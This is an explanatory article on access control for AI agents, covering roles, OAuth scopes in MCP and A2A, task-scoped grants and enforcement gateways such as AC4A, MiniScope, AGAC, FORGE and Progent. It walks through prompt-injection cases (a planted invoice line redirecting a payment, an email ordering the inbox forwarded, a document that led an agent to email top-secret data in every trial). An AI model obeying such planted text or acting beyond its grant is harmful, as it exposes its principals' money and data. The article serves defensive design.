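# Permission rules for networks of AI agents: preventing unauthorised and conflicting actions

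## How agents act through APIs, and what permission rules do

An AI agent is a language model that repeatedly plans a step, calls other software to carry it out, and reads the result before planning the next. It makes these calls through APIs (application programming interfaces), the sets of requests that programs accept from other programs. Agents use APIs to look up customer records, send mail, order goods and move money. A company may run many agents at once, and they often share databases, budgets and servers. Permission rules state what each agent may do to these resources. Most of the theory behind the rules is older than language models and comes from access control, the part of computer security concerned with who may do what to which resource.

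### From a tool call to an effect

A language model only produces text, so it cannot read or change a database by itself. It can write a tool call, a structured request that names an operation and gives its arguments, such as `place_order` with a supplier number and an amount. Ordinary software around the model reads this text and sends the request to the API. The service behind the API runs the operation, and the software adds the result to the model's input for its next step.

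The effect of an API call is whatever it changes or discloses in the world, and the call's name can be a poor guide to that effect. Wei and Xiong (2026) point out in *Access Control for Agentic AI* that permission to use a `mail.send` tool does not determine which mail the agent sends. Similarly, a `place_order` call can buy a box of paper or a rack of servers.

The service also needs to know who is asking, so the agent's software attaches a credential to the request, such as a password, key or token, as proof of identity. The party identified by the credential is the principal, which can be a person, organisation, service or agent. Saltzer and Schroeder (1975), in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*, defined a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as the unit of accountability. The service checks the credential to establish who is making the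 request (authentication) and separately decides whether that principal may do what it asks (authorization). Zhou and Zhang (2026), in *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, draw a similar distinction between the tools an agent can invoke, which its tool list shows, and what it is permitted to invoke, which authorization governs.

### MCP, A2A and their credentials

The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which Anthropic released in November 2024, is an open standard for connecting agents to tools. A company that wants agents to use its service runs an MCP server for it. The agent's MCP client requests the server's list of tools and receives each tool's name, description and a schema that defines the arguments it accepts. The model picks a tool, and the client sends a call with the tool's name and arguments. Since the revision dated 28 July 2026, each call is a self-contained request that any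 copy of the server can handle (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

MCP takes its handling of credentials from OAuth, the web standard that lets a person give one application limited access to an account held with another. Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026) describes the exchange:

1. The client sends a request without a token. The server answers with error 401 and tells the client where to find the authorization server, the service that issues tokens.
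2. The user, if there is one, consents, and the authorization server issues an access token. The token carries scopes, which are short labels such as `files:read`.
3. The client attaches the token to every later request. The MCP server checks that the token is valid and names that server as its intended audience.
4. If the token is valid but its scopes are too narrow, the server should answer with error 403 and name the scopes the operation needs. The client can then ask for a wider token.

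Servers that run as local programs on the agent's own machine skip this exchange and take their credentials from the environment they start in.

The whole mechanism is optional. The Model Context Protocol's page on tools requires servers to "implement proper access controls", but leaves each operator to work out how, and many have not. Wei and Xiong cite a 2026 measurement of 7,973 live remote MCP servers, of which 40.55% exposed their tools with no authentication at all. Some of those servers may offer nothing that needs protecting, but the researchers also tested 119 servers that did use OAuth and found at least one authentication flaw in every one.

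Even a flawless token specifies little about what an agent may do. Zhou and Zhang describe MCP's scopes as coarse, and Wei and Xiong trace how a precise instruction loses detail as it passes down through a system. "Send summary S to Alice" becomes a credential that permits sending mail, and then a check that the token is valid. All the checks pass, even though none of them enforces that the recipient is Alice.

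Agent2Agent (A2A) links agents to each other. Google launched it in April 2025 and later donated it to the Linux Foundation. The first stable version followed in March 2026, and in August 2026 A2A moved to the Agentic AI Foundation, which also hosts MCP (Agentic AI Foundation, *A2A joins AAIF’s open agentic stack*, 2026). An agent that offers services over A2A publishes an Agent Card, which lists its skills, its address and the credentials it requires. Another agent reads the card and sends the first agent a message or a task. Jones and Blount (2026), in *Where A2A fits in the open agent ecosystem*, illustrate the different roles of MCP and A2A with a restaurant manager's agent, which uses MCP to read the restaurant's inventory and A2A to ask suppliers' agents for prices and delivery dates. A supplier's agent may take several turns to complete the job, propose a substitute ingredient, or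 pause until it gets further authorization. The restaurant does not see the internal workings of the supplier's agent.

An Agent Card can carry a digital signature that lets a reader verify that nobody has altered it. Wei and Xiong note that the signature establishes who the other agent claims to be but does not limit the authority that a delegating agent passes to it. The lack of a limit matters a good deal once agents hand work down a chain.

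### Three agents and one budget

Suppose three agents handle a company's purchasing. They share a $10,000 budget and a database of suppliers' prices and bank details.

| Agent | Role | What the company wants to allow |
|---|---|---|
| Purchasing agent | Purchaser | Place orders of up to $6,000 each |
| Approval agent | Approver | Approve those orders |
| Payments agent | Payer | Pay approved invoices |

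The rules set four kinds of limit: who does which job, how large one order may be, what must happen before a payment, and how much everyone may spend in total. The standard permission model handles the first well and each of the others less well than the one before.

### Role-based access control

The standard permission model is role-based access control (RBAC). A role is a named set of permissions tied to a job, and a permission is a rule entry that allows a specific operation on a specific resource. Administrators attach permissions to roles and roles to principals, never permissions directly to principals. Fifty agents that do the same job with 20 permissions each would need 1,000 direct entries. With a shared role, they need 20 entries for the role's permissions and 50 to assign the role to the agents, or 70 in total. When one agent replaces another, the administrator changes a single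 entry.

Multi-user systems used roles in the 1970s, but the formal model came later. In *Role-Based Access Controls*, Ferraiolo and Kuhn (1992) criticised the practice, then widespread outside the military, of letting users pass on their access to a file as they saw fit. They argued that in many organisations the data belongs to the organisation, not its users. A hospital can allow a doctor to prescribe medicine without allowing the doctor to pass that power to a nurse. In *Role-Based Access Control Models*, Sandhu, Coyne and colleagues (1996) then set out four models: a base model; one that adds hierarchies, in which senior roles inherit the permissions of junior ones; one that adds constraints on who may hold what; and one that adds both. According to NIST's timeline, a later proposal by Sandhu, Ferraiolo and Kuhn became an American industry standard in 2004. In the 1996 article, Sandhu,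 Coyne and colleagues treated users as human beings for simplicity, but noted that the concept could also cover "intelligent autonomous agents such as robots".

Written for agents, the base model has these parts:

- A, R and P are the sets of agents, roles and permissions.
- AA ⊆ A × R is the agent assignment. The pair (a, r) is in AA if agent a may take on role r. (Sandhu and colleagues call this relation UA, for user assignment.)
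- PA ⊆ P × R is the permission assignment. The pair (p, r) is in PA if role r includes permission p.
- A session s is a stretch of work by one agent, agent(s). During the session some of the agent's roles are active, and all of them must come from its assignments: active(s) ⊆ {r : (agent(s), r) ∈ AA}.

Both assignments are many-to-many. An agent can have several roles and a role several agents, and the same goes for roles and permissions. The test for a request is then one line:

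**allow(s, p) if and only if some role r in active(s) has (p, r) ∈ PA.**

If the purchasing agent asks to pay an invoice, the system finds that the agent's only active role is Purchaser, finds no pair linking that role to the payment permission, and refuses. An agent with both a harmless role and a powerful one can keep the powerful one switched off until a task needs it, and the system ignores that role's permissions while it is off.

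Ferraiolo and Kuhn had stated nearly the same test as three rules: a principal must have an active role, it must be authorized to hold that role, and the role must be authorized to perform the operation. They phrased the last rule as "only if", so further restrictions can apply. For example, a trainee can hold the supervisor's role but be allowed to perform only some of its operations.

How much the test achieves depends on how permissions are defined. Sandhu and colleagues treat permissions as "uninterpreted symbols", which can stand for something quite specific. Ferraiolo and Kuhn give the example of a bank where tellers enter deposits and an accounting supervisor enters corrections. Both need to read and write the same files, so giving them different powers requires permissions such as "deposit" and "correct" instead of "read" and "write". The company can likewise define "place an order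 of up to $6,000" as one permission, if somebody writes the code to check the amount.

"Pay *approved* invoices" is harder because one step depends on an earlier one. Sandhu and colleagues give the example of a purchase requisition that has to pass through several steps before it becomes an order, and they place this kind of case outside the scope of RBAC. Handling it requires other controls in addition to RBAC. The $10,000 doesn't appear in AA or PA either.

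Attribute-based access control (ABAC) can express more of this. In *Guide to Attribute Based Access Control (ABAC) Definition and Considerations*, Hu, Ferraiolo and colleagues (2014) define it as granting or denying a request by checking attributes of the requester and the resource, and conditions such as the time of day, against a written policy. Their example is a rule that lets all nurse practitioners in cardiology view the records of heart patients. The rule doesn't list individual nurses or records, so it automatically covers nurse practitioners who join the department later. RBAC is roughly the special case in which the policy uses only one attribute, the role. With roles alone, a hospital that also wanted to check a nurse's location and recent privacy training would need a separate role for each combination, a problem known as role explosion.

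An attribute-based rule for the payments agent could allow a payment if the requester's role is Payer and the invoice's status is "approved". The rule is only as reliable as the status field, and anyone who can write to that field can in effect approve payments. Attributes also ease only part of the problem agents create for fixed roles, because an agent chooses its steps while it works and nobody knows beforehand exactly which permissions it will need.

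### Principles behind the rules

RBAC and ABAC are ways of writing permission rules. A few older principles guide what the rules should contain, and an administrator can set up a well-formed RBAC system that violates some of these principles.

Least privilege requires that a principal have no more authority than its job needs. Ferraiolo and Kuhn break this into steps: identify the job, determine the smallest set of permissions it needs, and confine the principal to that set. The payments agent needs to read suppliers' bank details but not edit them. If it cannot edit them, neither can an attacker who gains control of it.

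Default deny means refusing every request that no rule explicitly allows. *A Contemporary Look at Saltzer and Schroeder’s 1975 Design Principles* lists the idea under its original name, fail-safe defaults. Default deny makes forgotten rules easier to notice, because an agent that needs the missing permission cannot do its work and somebody complains. If the system instead allows requests by default, a forgotten rule lets agents take actions that should be refused, and the mistake may go unnoticed for years. The RBAC test denies by default, because a missing pair in PA means no access.

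Separation of duty forbids any one principal from performing two sensitive steps of the same process. For example, nobody should both initiate a payment and authorize it. Ferraiolo and Kuhn distinguish a static version, in which no one may hold both roles, from a dynamic one, in which a person may hold both but may not authorize a payment they initiated. The dynamic version is more flexible, but the system must record who did what. Both versions assume that different identities belong to different actors. Sandhu and colleagues warn that separation breaks down when one individual has two user accounts. This is a concern with agents too, because the company could run its purchasing agent and its approval agent on the same model, and an argument that misleads one might well mislead the other.

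Applying permission rules takes software with two functions. The decision point compares a request with the policy and returns an answer, and the enforcement point intercepts the request and carries the answer out. One program may do both jobs. An MCP server that checks a token and then refuses the call is an enforcement point, and so is a proxy between the agent and its tools. The policy controls only requests that pass through an enforcement point. If the payments agent also has the bank's password in a configuration file, it can bypass the enforcement point and act without any check against the policy.

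A confused deputy is a program tricked into using its authority for someone who lacks it. Suppose a supplier sends an invoice with a line of text telling the reader to pay into a different account. The supplier has no authority over the company's money, but the payments agent that reads the invoice does. If the agent obeys, RBAC allows the request, because it carries a valid token and comes from the right agent, in a role that includes the operation. Wei and Xiong see agents as especially exposed, because an agent that holds a user's credential is a deputy, and a model generates its judgment anew each time.

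### Unauthorised actions and conflicts

Permission rules are meant to prevent two failures. The first is an action that nobody authorised. Sometimes the system can recognise such an action from the request alone, as when the purchasing agent tries to pay an invoice. The diverted payment is also unauthorised, even though every entry in the policy permits it, because the authority given for the task (the grant) was only to pay the supplier what the company owed. A good result doesn't show that the agent's actions were authorised either. Zhou and Zhang describe an assistant that has to prepare a report from approved records. It can process the records locally or send them to an outside service. The report may be equally good either way, but using the outside service discloses the records to another party, and that disclosure needs separate permission.

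The other failure is a conflict, of which there are two kinds. The first is a rule conflict, where one rule allows a request and another forbids it. For example, the purchasing rules might allow any order of up to $6,000, while a finance department rule forbids orders from suppliers whose tax documents have lapsed. A $2,000 order from such a supplier would be allowed by the first rule and forbidden by the second. The base RBAC model cannot produce this contradiction because its permissions only allow actions; Sandhu and colleagues handle refusals separately, as constraints. The contradiction can arise when a policy mixes rules that allow with rules that forbid, or when two departments each write a policy for the same agent.

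In an action conflict, the rules are consistent but the outcome is still wrong. Suppose the purchasing agent works on two tasks at once and places a $6,000 order for each. Both orders are within its limit. The approval agent checks each order against the remaining budget of $10,000 before either has been deducted, so it approves both, and the company has committed $12,000. If the agent had checked the second order after the first was deducted, it would have found only $4,000 and refused. Wei and Xiong make the general point that two agents that may each make one purchase will buy two. Adding a rule that no order may exceed the remaining budget would not prevent this, since both orders satisfied that rule when they were checked. Preventing the conflict requires controlling the timing of the actions as well as their content.

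## Giving agents identities, roles and task-limited permissions

Every permission rule applies to some principal, so a company that deploys an agent must first decide which principal the agent acts as. The quick option is to give the agent the credentials of the person it works for. The alternative is to register the agent as a separate principal with its own credentials and permissions.

### Borrowed credentials and separate identities

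Suppose Dana, who runs purchasing, connects the purchasing agent to the company's systems with her own login. The agent can now do whatever Dana can do. If she can edit suppliers' bank details and read her team's salary records, so can the agent, although it needs neither permission to order paper. When the agent places an order, the system logs it as Dana's, so nobody reading the log later can tell her orders from the agent's. To stop the agent, an administrator has to revoke Dana's login, which stops her work too.

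Borrowing a login also undermines separation of duty. If the approval agent uses Dana's login too, the system records both the order and its approval under her name. A rule against approving one's own orders would then block every order, and without that rule the approval is worthless as a check.

An agent with its own identity can have far fewer permissions than any employee, and an administrator can suspend it alone. But a separate identity creates a difficulty when one agent serves many people. If the agent may read files that some of those people may not, it can summarise the files for them and so become a confused deputy. To prevent this, the agent can act under its own identity on behalf of a named user, with each service allowing only what both of them may do. The log then holds more information:

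| Log field | Borrowed login | Own identity |
|---|---|---|
| Principal | Dana | Purchasing agent |
| On behalf of | (empty) | Dana |
| Role | Head of purchasing | Purchaser |
| Action | Place order, $2,000 | Place order, $2,000 |

Microsoft warned in July 2026 guidance on agent permissions that teams consistently fail to decide whether an agent acts as itself, as its user, or as some mix of the two. The problem tends to emerge after an incident, when the logs may show which tool ran but investigators cannot tell who authorised the action, under what role, or whether it was within the intended limits.

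### Microsoft's recommended practice

For the purchasing agent, the July guidance would work roughly as follows:

1. The company registers a dedicated identity for the agent, names a human owner and writes down the agent's purpose. It does not reuse an old service account or share one password among several agents, because a shared password hides which agent acted and makes revocation slow.
2. Administrators build roles around small tasks, such as "Create a draft ticket", instead of around departments. They separate reading from writing, and require extra approval for deletions, exports and changes to privileges.
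3. They limit each role by resource, by data and by operation, and give the agent only an approved set of tools.
4. The agent keeps the same identity permanently, with a minimal role. When a workflow needs more, the system adds narrow privileges for the length of that workflow and then removes them. Microsoft calls this just-in-time elevation.
5. Each log entry records the agent, its role and effective scope, the resource, the action, the time and any user it acted for. It also carries a correlation ID, a shared label that links the agent's task to the tool call and to the change in the system behind the tool.
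6. The company rehearses shutting the agent down, including the step of invalidating its tokens.

Microsoft gives two examples of how permissions grow when nobody limits them to an agent's task. In the first, a team gives an agent a broad "Reader" role because its first job only involves reading. The job then expands to fixing the problems the agent finds, and the team grants wide write access without redesigning the role. In the second, an agent has access to email, files, a ticketing system and a code repository. Each connection looks harmless alone, but together they let the agent combine data and take actions that nobody approved as a whole.

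This advice comes from a vendor that sells identity software, and it includes no measurements. Much of it is ordinary good practice for any automated account. The advice to fit roles to tasks matters most for agents, but it is harder to follow than it sounds.

### A role table for the purchasing agents

Here is one way to write out the roles of the three purchasing agents:

| Role | May read | May do |
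|---|---|---|
| Purchaser | Supplier prices, delivery terms, past orders, remaining budget | Place an order of up to $6,000, amend an open order, cancel an open order, message a supplier |
| Approver | Submitted orders, remaining budget, suppliers' tax status | Approve an order of up to $6,000, reject an order |
| Payer | Approved invoices, suppliers' bank details | Pay an approved invoice, mark an invoice as paid |

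No agent may hold more than one of these roles. None of the roles can edit bank details. The Payer can mark an invoice as paid but not as approved.

Suppose Dana asks the purchasing agent which supplier could deliver 50 boxes of paper by Friday at the lowest price. The task needs two permissions, to read prices and to read delivery terms. The Purchaser role has eight, including six the task doesn't need, and four of those six let the agent change something outside itself. If a supplier's product description contains a hidden instruction to place an order, the agent has the permission to carry it out.

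Wei and Xiong propose an Over-grant Index to measure this kind of excess. With C for the set of effects granted and E for the smallest set that would be enough for the task, the index is

**|C \ E| / |C ∪ E|**

The index is 0 when the grant fits the task exactly and 1 when the task needed nothing in the grant. If each permission counts as one effect, the Purchaser role scores 6/8, or 0.75. Splitting the role into separate read and write roles, as Microsoft advises, would leave the agent with four permissions for this task, two of them excess. The index would fall only to 0.5, even though the agent could no longer order anything. Because the index gives unnecessary permission to view the budget the same weight as unnecessary permission to spend it, it needs to be accompanied by some measure of severity.

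### Why a role fits an agent loosely

Splitting roles further would reduce excess permissions. For conventional software, an administrator could keep splitting until each role granted only the permissions a program needs. A programmer writes a payroll program's calls in advance, for example, so the administrator can list them and grant only those permissions. An agent chooses its calls while it works, so the administrator cannot list them beforehand.

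Different plans for the same goal can also need different permissions. To find a cheaper paper supplier, for example, an agent could compare prices already in the company's database or upload the company's purchase history to an outside price-comparison service. Both plans might find the same supplier, but the upload would reveal to a third party what the company buys and how much it pays. A role that permits both plans lets the agent disclose the purchase history on every task it does, while one that permits only the database search means the agent can't finish the task when the database has no suitable supplier.

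Zhou and Zhang conclude that least privilege has to start with the choice of plan. Let Π_q(g) be the set of plans that achieve goal g to at least quality q, A(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and G the permissions the agent already has. The agent should look for

**a plan π in Π_q(g) such that A(π) ⊆ G**

and request more authority only if it finds none. Without this search, a system could calculate the exact permissions for the upload, remove every unnecessary one, and still grant too much, because comparing prices in the database would have done the job. Sometimes no plan is clearly the least intrusive. One may need access to sensitive internal files, and another may need to send less sensitive data outside the company. Zhou and Zhang suggest presenting such plans as options with their trade-offs stated.

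Roles still keep administration manageable, since the company can add a fourth purchasing agent with a single entry. They help with audits, because a reviewer can understand what the agents are for much more easily from three roles than from thousands of permission sets generated for individual tasks. Roles also make it easy to state separation of duty as a rule that no agent may be both Purchaser and Approver. And a role can limit the permissions an agent may receive, while another mechanism chooses a smaller set for each task.

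### Narrowing a role to the task

Noyan (2026), in *Dynamic Capability Scoping for Enterprise AI Agents*, proposed a system that limits an agent's permissions to those its task needs. For example, an engineering agent summarising one page of an internal wiki needs one permission, but its role also allows twelve other tools. Before the agent starts, a classifier (a separate, smaller model) reads the user's task description and predicts which permissions the task needs. The agent receives only the predicted permissions that its role allows. The classifier takes no input from the agent, because a compromised agent would invent reasons for needing every permission.

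A follow-up paper, *Empirical Evaluation of Task-Based Permission Scoping Architecture for AI Agents* (Noyan, 2026), tested the system on 100 tasks at a fictional company with six departments and 15 permissions. The baseline agent had all 15. The severity score gave each permission one to three points according to its risk, for a total of 31.

| Control | Permissions removed, on average | Severity-weighted exposure removed |
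|---|---|---|
| Role ceiling alone | 3.55 of 15 | 27.9% |
| Role ceiling and task classifier | 12.61 of 15 | 84.4% |

Roles alone left agents with more than 11 of the 15 permissions. The classifier removed most of the permissions they didn't need, but the system also removed at least one necessary permission in 23% of tasks. The table counts those removals as gains. Noyan had decided beforehand that a usable system should remove necessary permissions in fewer than 10% of tasks and have an average precision of at least 0.90. No configuration met both conditions. The test was also fairly easy for the classifier, because language models had written the tasks and labelled them using a single company policy, and real requests are likely to be messier.

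Adding the role ceiling to the classifier reduced exposure by only another 0.2 percentage points, all of it in two tasks where the ceiling blocked something the agent needed. But these were ordinary tasks with no attacker. If an attacker can tamper with the task description, they can get the classifier to grant too much, and the ceiling then limits the damage.

Noyan also tried rules against dangerous combinations of permissions, such as reading the database and making web requests in the same task. Microsoft has a similar concern about connections that look harmless separately. The rules made no difference when the classifier was working. Without it, they cut the role ceilings of three departments by 11.5% to 13.6%, measured by severity, but blocked between 6% and 31% of those departments' legitimate tasks. Nearly all the blocked tasks needed only one permission from the forbidden pair,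 but the agents also had the other because it came with the role.

Part of the remaining excess came from how the permissions were defined. The permission to read the database alone made up 34% of the severity-weighted excess that the classifier still granted. It covered both harmless and sensitive data, so even a perfect classifier could not have granted access to one without the other. This permission restricted very little beyond the choice of tool, whereas *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) lists five levels at which least privilege should apply: the tools an agent can see, whether the current step needs the tool, the arguments of the call, the amount of data returned, and the authority passed to any sub-agent.

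### AC4A: permissions over resources

Sharma and Grossman (2026), in *AC4A*, attach permissions to the resources themselves, arranged in a hierarchy like folders on a computer. Their system works in four steps:

1. A developer describes the application's resources as a tree. In a calendar, for instance, years contain months and months contain days.
2. The user grants permissions, each of which pairs part of the tree with an action. `Year(2026)::Month(June)` with the action "read" covers every day in June 2026. A question mark stands for any value, so `Year(?)::Month(January)` means January of every year.
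3. When the agent calls an API, AC4A intercepts the call. A function that the developer has written translates the operation and its arguments into the permissions the call needs.
4. AC4A subtracts what the user has granted from what the call needs, and lets the call through only if nothing remains.

For the subtraction, let R₀ be the resources the call needs for some action, and h₁, …, h_k the resources the user has granted for that action. Each grant removes what it covers:

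**Rᵢ = what remains of Rᵢ₋₁ after subtracting hᵢ**

AC4A allows the call if R_k is empty for every action involved. If the agent asks for all events from 1 June to 31 July but only has permission to read June, July is not covered, so AC4A refuses the call and shows the user what was missing. Permission to read June does not let the agent create an event in June, because AC4A checks each action separately.

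In the purchasing database, each supplier could have one branch for prices and another for bank details. The purchasing agent would get "read" permission on `Supplier(?)::Prices` and no permissions on the bank details branch. These limits apply whichever tool the agent uses to reach the data. Sharma and Grossman enforce the same permissions on agents that work through a web browser by covering the forbidden parts of a page before the agent sees it.

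The researchers tried AC4A on a game of tic-tac-toe and on a flight booking that involved Outlook Calendar, the travel site Expedia and a payment wallet. The agent began the booking with no permissions. AC4A blocked it from reading the June calendar until the user granted access, and even then it could not read July or add an event on 29 June. The agent could search for flights once it had permission to read them, but could not book one until the user allowed that specific booking. AC4A then blocked it from reading the credit card. The checks worked as designed in these tests, but the researchers triggered the forbidden requests themselves, so the demonstration does not measure how often AC4A would stop a real mistake or obstruct useful work.

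AC4A depends heavily on the developer's translation in step 3. If the function labels a call as reading January when it also reads into February, AC4A enforces the wrong limit and cannot detect the error. Sharma and Grossman consider the work of writing and maintaining these functions AC4A's most significant practical limitation. On web pages, any element that nobody has mapped stays visible, whereas default deny would hide it. The permissions also cannot compare amounts. To allow purchases under $200, a developer has to model them as a separate kind of resource, and the $6,000 limit on orders would need the same workaround. Permissions last until somebody removes them, so an agent that received write access to move one meeting could later use it to delete another on the same day.

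### MiniScope: permissions to cover a plan

AC4A enforces the permissions a user grants but does not determine which ones a task needs. *MiniScope* (Zhu, Tseng and colleagues, 2025) calculates these from the agent's plan, using the OAuth scopes that services such as Gmail and Slack already publish. Each scope permits specific API methods, the individual operations a service offers.

A scope's name is a poor guide to how much it permits. In Google Calendar, the scope for reading events sounds broader than the one for reading public events, but it permits fewer methods. MiniScope therefore compares the methods each scope permits, and places one scope beneath another if the larger scope includes all of the smaller one's methods. The resulting hierarchy is often more complex than a tree, and 24 of Google Calendar's 37 methods can be reached by more than one path.

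Given a plan, MiniScope looks for the cheapest set of scopes that covers every call. Let xₛ be 1 if it selects scope s and 0 if not:

**minimise Σₛ cost(s) · xₛ, such that for every call in the plan, at least one selected scope permits it**

MiniScope measures each scope by the number of methods it permits. Suppose a plan needs two calls. Scope A permits the first call and two other methods, three in all. Scope B permits the second call and three other methods, four in all. Scope C permits both calls and three other methods, five in all. Picking the narrowest scope for each call separately gives A and B, whose counts add up to seven. MiniScope picks C because its count is lower than that total.

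MiniScope then shows the user any scopes the agent does not yet have. The user can allow them once, for the session or always, or refuse. MiniScope keeps the real credentials and gives the agent only a session token. When the agent makes a call, MiniScope checks it against the permissions behind that token and attaches the real credentials if the call passes. In one of the paper's examples, a user asks an agent to answer an email that contains an instruction to delete the message afterwards. The agent adds the deletion to its plan, so MiniScope has to request full access to the mailbox, which gives the user a chance to notice that something is wrong.

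Zhu and colleagues tested MiniScope on ten real applications, using requests generated by a language model. It added 1% to 6% to the running time. When they asked language models to choose the scopes instead, the models permitted on average between 1.03 and 2.19 times as many methods as MiniScope did, depending on the model and the complexity of the task. Those models were from 2025, and current ones may choose better. MiniScope also found excess permissions in six of the connectors that link ChatGPT and Claude to outside services. ChatGPT's Gmail connector, for example, requested scopes that covered 50 methods when 32 would have been enough. The excess scopes allowed it to modify and delete mail, although it was advertised as read-only.

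Less encouragingly, users had to confirm permissions for 18% to 60% of requests in a simulation of three months of Gmail use, depending on how cautious they were. Somebody who sees a prompt for every second request may well stop reading them, and could then approve the unauthorised action in the email example.

MiniScope's choice of scopes also depends on how it counts. *Incomparable Minima in Agent Tool Authorization* (2026) points out that MiniScope uses its cost model to choose between any remaining scopes, and that the MiniScope paper does not discuss whether the best answer is unique. Counting methods can favour a scope with three destructive operations over one with ten harmless ones. Zhu and colleagues allow for other cost models but do not compare any.

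MiniScope also does not restrict what an agent does within a scope it has been granted, so an agent with permission to send mail can send it to anyone. The researchers considered only single agents, so their design does not cover a budget shared by three. Zhou and Zhang observe that MiniScope minimises the permissions for a plan but does not look for a less intrusive plan. For example, if the purchasing agent proposes to upload the purchase history, MiniScope finds the smallest permission that allows the upload.

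### AGAC: authority as a set of effects

Wei and Xiong's model, AGAC (short for Agentic Access Control), starts from what the user wants to happen and leaves the choice of tools for later. Its basic unit is the effect, which they define as

**e = (act, r, recipients, δ)**

where act is an action such as reading, disclosing or spending, r is the resource, recipients are those who receive something (if anyone does), and δ is an amount (if there is one). Permission to send mail is not an effect. Disclosing a particular summary to Alice is.

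A grant is a set of effects for one task, with conditions attached. Someone issues it before the agent makes a plan. Wei and Xiong give the example of a user who asks an assistant to prepare a summary of third-quarter expenses and send it to the user's manager, Alice:

| Component | Meaning | In the example |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Who gives the authority | The user |
| Subject | Who receives it | The assistant |
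| Task | What the authority is for | The third-quarter report |
| C | The effects allowed | Read the third-quarter receipts; disclose the summary to Alice |
| O | What must be true before release | The manager has approved the summary |
| X | Which sources may settle open details | The HR directory may identify the recipient |
| Δ | How long and where the grant is valid | 24 hours, on the user's device, with at most one level of delegation |
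| Version | Which edition of the grant is in force | 1 |

(Wei and Xiong call the entries in O obligations, although here they are conditions to meet beforehand, not duties that follow an action.)

Suppose the assistant could write the summary either on the user's device or through an outside analysis service. The local plan produces only effects in C, but the other plan would also disclose the receipts to the service, which C does not include. The system therefore offers the local plan first and presents the outside service as a request for more authority, naming the disclosure involved. If a receipt contains the words "also copy finance-bob", the assistant may try to send Bob the summary. That disclosure is not in C either, so software that checks calls against the grant would block it.

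A grant could also address the diverted invoice payment, which the Payer role permits. It could cover one invoice, letting the payments agent spend up to $2,400 from the purchasing budget and pay only the supplier's account on file. A payment to any other account would then fall outside the grant.

Wei and Xiong present AGAC as an extension of older models. If an administrator derives C from the agent's role, the grant keeps the administrative convenience of RBAC, while the other components narrow it to the task. The company could keep its three roles as upper limits on permissions and issue a grant under one of them for each order or invoice.

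AGAC is so far a specification. Wei and Xiong prove several results about it under stated assumptions, but they have not measured its performance in deployment, and they leave open what resources it would need to run. It also moves some of the difficulty to the person who writes the grant. It is easy to name one manager as the recipient of one report, but a grant for "sort out the paper supply" would have to anticipate which suppliers the agent may contact, what it may tell them and how much it may commit. A user who finds that tedious will probably write a loose grant.

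## Checking each action before it runs

A role or grant limits an agent only if an enforcement point checks each of the agent's calls against it before the call takes effect. The enforcement point is often a gateway between the agent and the services it uses.

### One payment, step by step

Suppose the payments agent has a grant to pay invoice 1047, for $2,400, to the supplier's account on file. The invoice contains a planted line that asks for payment to a different account, and the agent follows it. It writes a `pay_invoice` call with the invoice number, the amount and the attacker's account number. The enforcement point then does the following:

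1. It intercepts the call. The enforcement point holds the bank's credential and the agent does not, so the agent has no other way to pay.
2. It verifies the agent's own credential, which establishes the principal, its role and the grant it is acting under.
3. It reads the arguments: invoice 1047, $2,400, and an account number.
4. It looks up facts that the call does not contain, such as whether somebody has approved the invoice and which account the company has on file. These have to come from the company's records, because a misled agent could supply false ones.
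5. It evaluates the policy. The operation, the invoice and the amount all match the grant, but the account does not.
6. It refuses the call, logs the attempt and returns the reason to the agent.

If the account had matched, the enforcement point would have attached the bank's credential and forwarded the call. The policy could also require it to hold certain payments until a person approves them.

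*Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) presents FORGE, a system that follows much the same sequence. In the paper's customer-service tests, FORGE's median decision took less than a millisecond. Refusals add more time than decisions do, because a refused agent has to try something else. In another test, the whole task took 35% to 104% longer with FORGE, partly for this reason.

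### Why the check sits outside the model

The company could instead write "only pay the account on file" in the agent's prompt, the instructions that the model receives along with its task. This needs no extra software, but the model receives the rule and the invoice as text in the same input, and whether it obeys the rule depends on how it weighs the two. An enforcement point compares two account numbers, so no wording in the invoice can change the result. *Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) makes the same argument about deletions, which a gateway can block until they are approved, even if the model ignores an instruction to ask first.

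Palumbo and colleagues compared the two approaches. They gave an agent access to classified files and an email tool, then asked it to summarise an outside document. The document contained instructions to email top-secret data to an outsider. With only a prompt warning against such leaks, the agent sent the data in all five trials, because it accepted the document's claim about a compliance audit. FORGE prevented the leak in all five trials under each of three policy configurations, and the agent could still send a legitimate report.

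Five trials with GPT-4.1-mini, a small model from 2025, are weak evidence of how often a current model would fail. Stronger models resist attacks better, but Muruaga cites a competition in which attackers got all 13 frontier models to comply at least sometimes, with success rates between 0.5% and 8.5%. Even a low success rate is a risk if an attacker can send many invoices, since only one has to work.

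Rules in the prompt still help by telling the agent what to attempt. In simulated airline customer service, Palumbo and colleagues kept the written policy in the prompt and added FORGE. The agents' success rate rose from 74.7% to 81.5%, probably because a refusal with a reason gave them a chance to correct their mistakes.

### Progent: rules on tools and arguments

Progent, which Shi, He and colleagues (2025), in *Progent*, describe, checks each tool call against a list of rules. A rule names a tool, allows or forbids it, and sets conditions on the arguments:

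**allow `pay_invoice` when invoice = 1047 and amount ≤ 2400 and account = [the supplier's account number]**

Conditions can compare numbers, check whether a value is in a list, or match a text pattern. Progent checks the rules that forbid calls before the rules that allow them, and blocks any call that matches no rule. When it blocks a call, it returns an error message explaining the refusal by default, but it can instead stop the agent or ask the user.

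The conditions cover only the arguments and fixed values, so somebody has to put the actual account number into the rule. Progent gives this job to a language model, which writes a policy for each task and updates it as the agent learns more. In the paper's main example, a user asks an agent to carry out the to-do list in an email from Alice:

- At first the policy allows only a search for that email.
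- The list asks for a summary of recent mail, posted to the user's Slack account. The policy model proposes adding the tools for this.
- Once the agent has looked up the user's Slack name, the policy model narrows the Slack rule to that one recipient.
- One of the recent emails contains an instruction to forward the whole inbox to an attacker. No rule allows `send_email`, so Progent blocks the call.

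The policy model also reads the results of tool calls, so an attacker might persuade it to add the missing rule. Progent therefore compares every proposed policy P′ with the current policy P. If A(P) is the set of calls that P allows, Progent applies the update automatically only when

**A(P′) ⊆ A(P)**

Any update to the rules that allows a new call needs approval. An SMT solver, a program that checks whether logical conditions can all be true at once, compares the old and new rules without using a language model.

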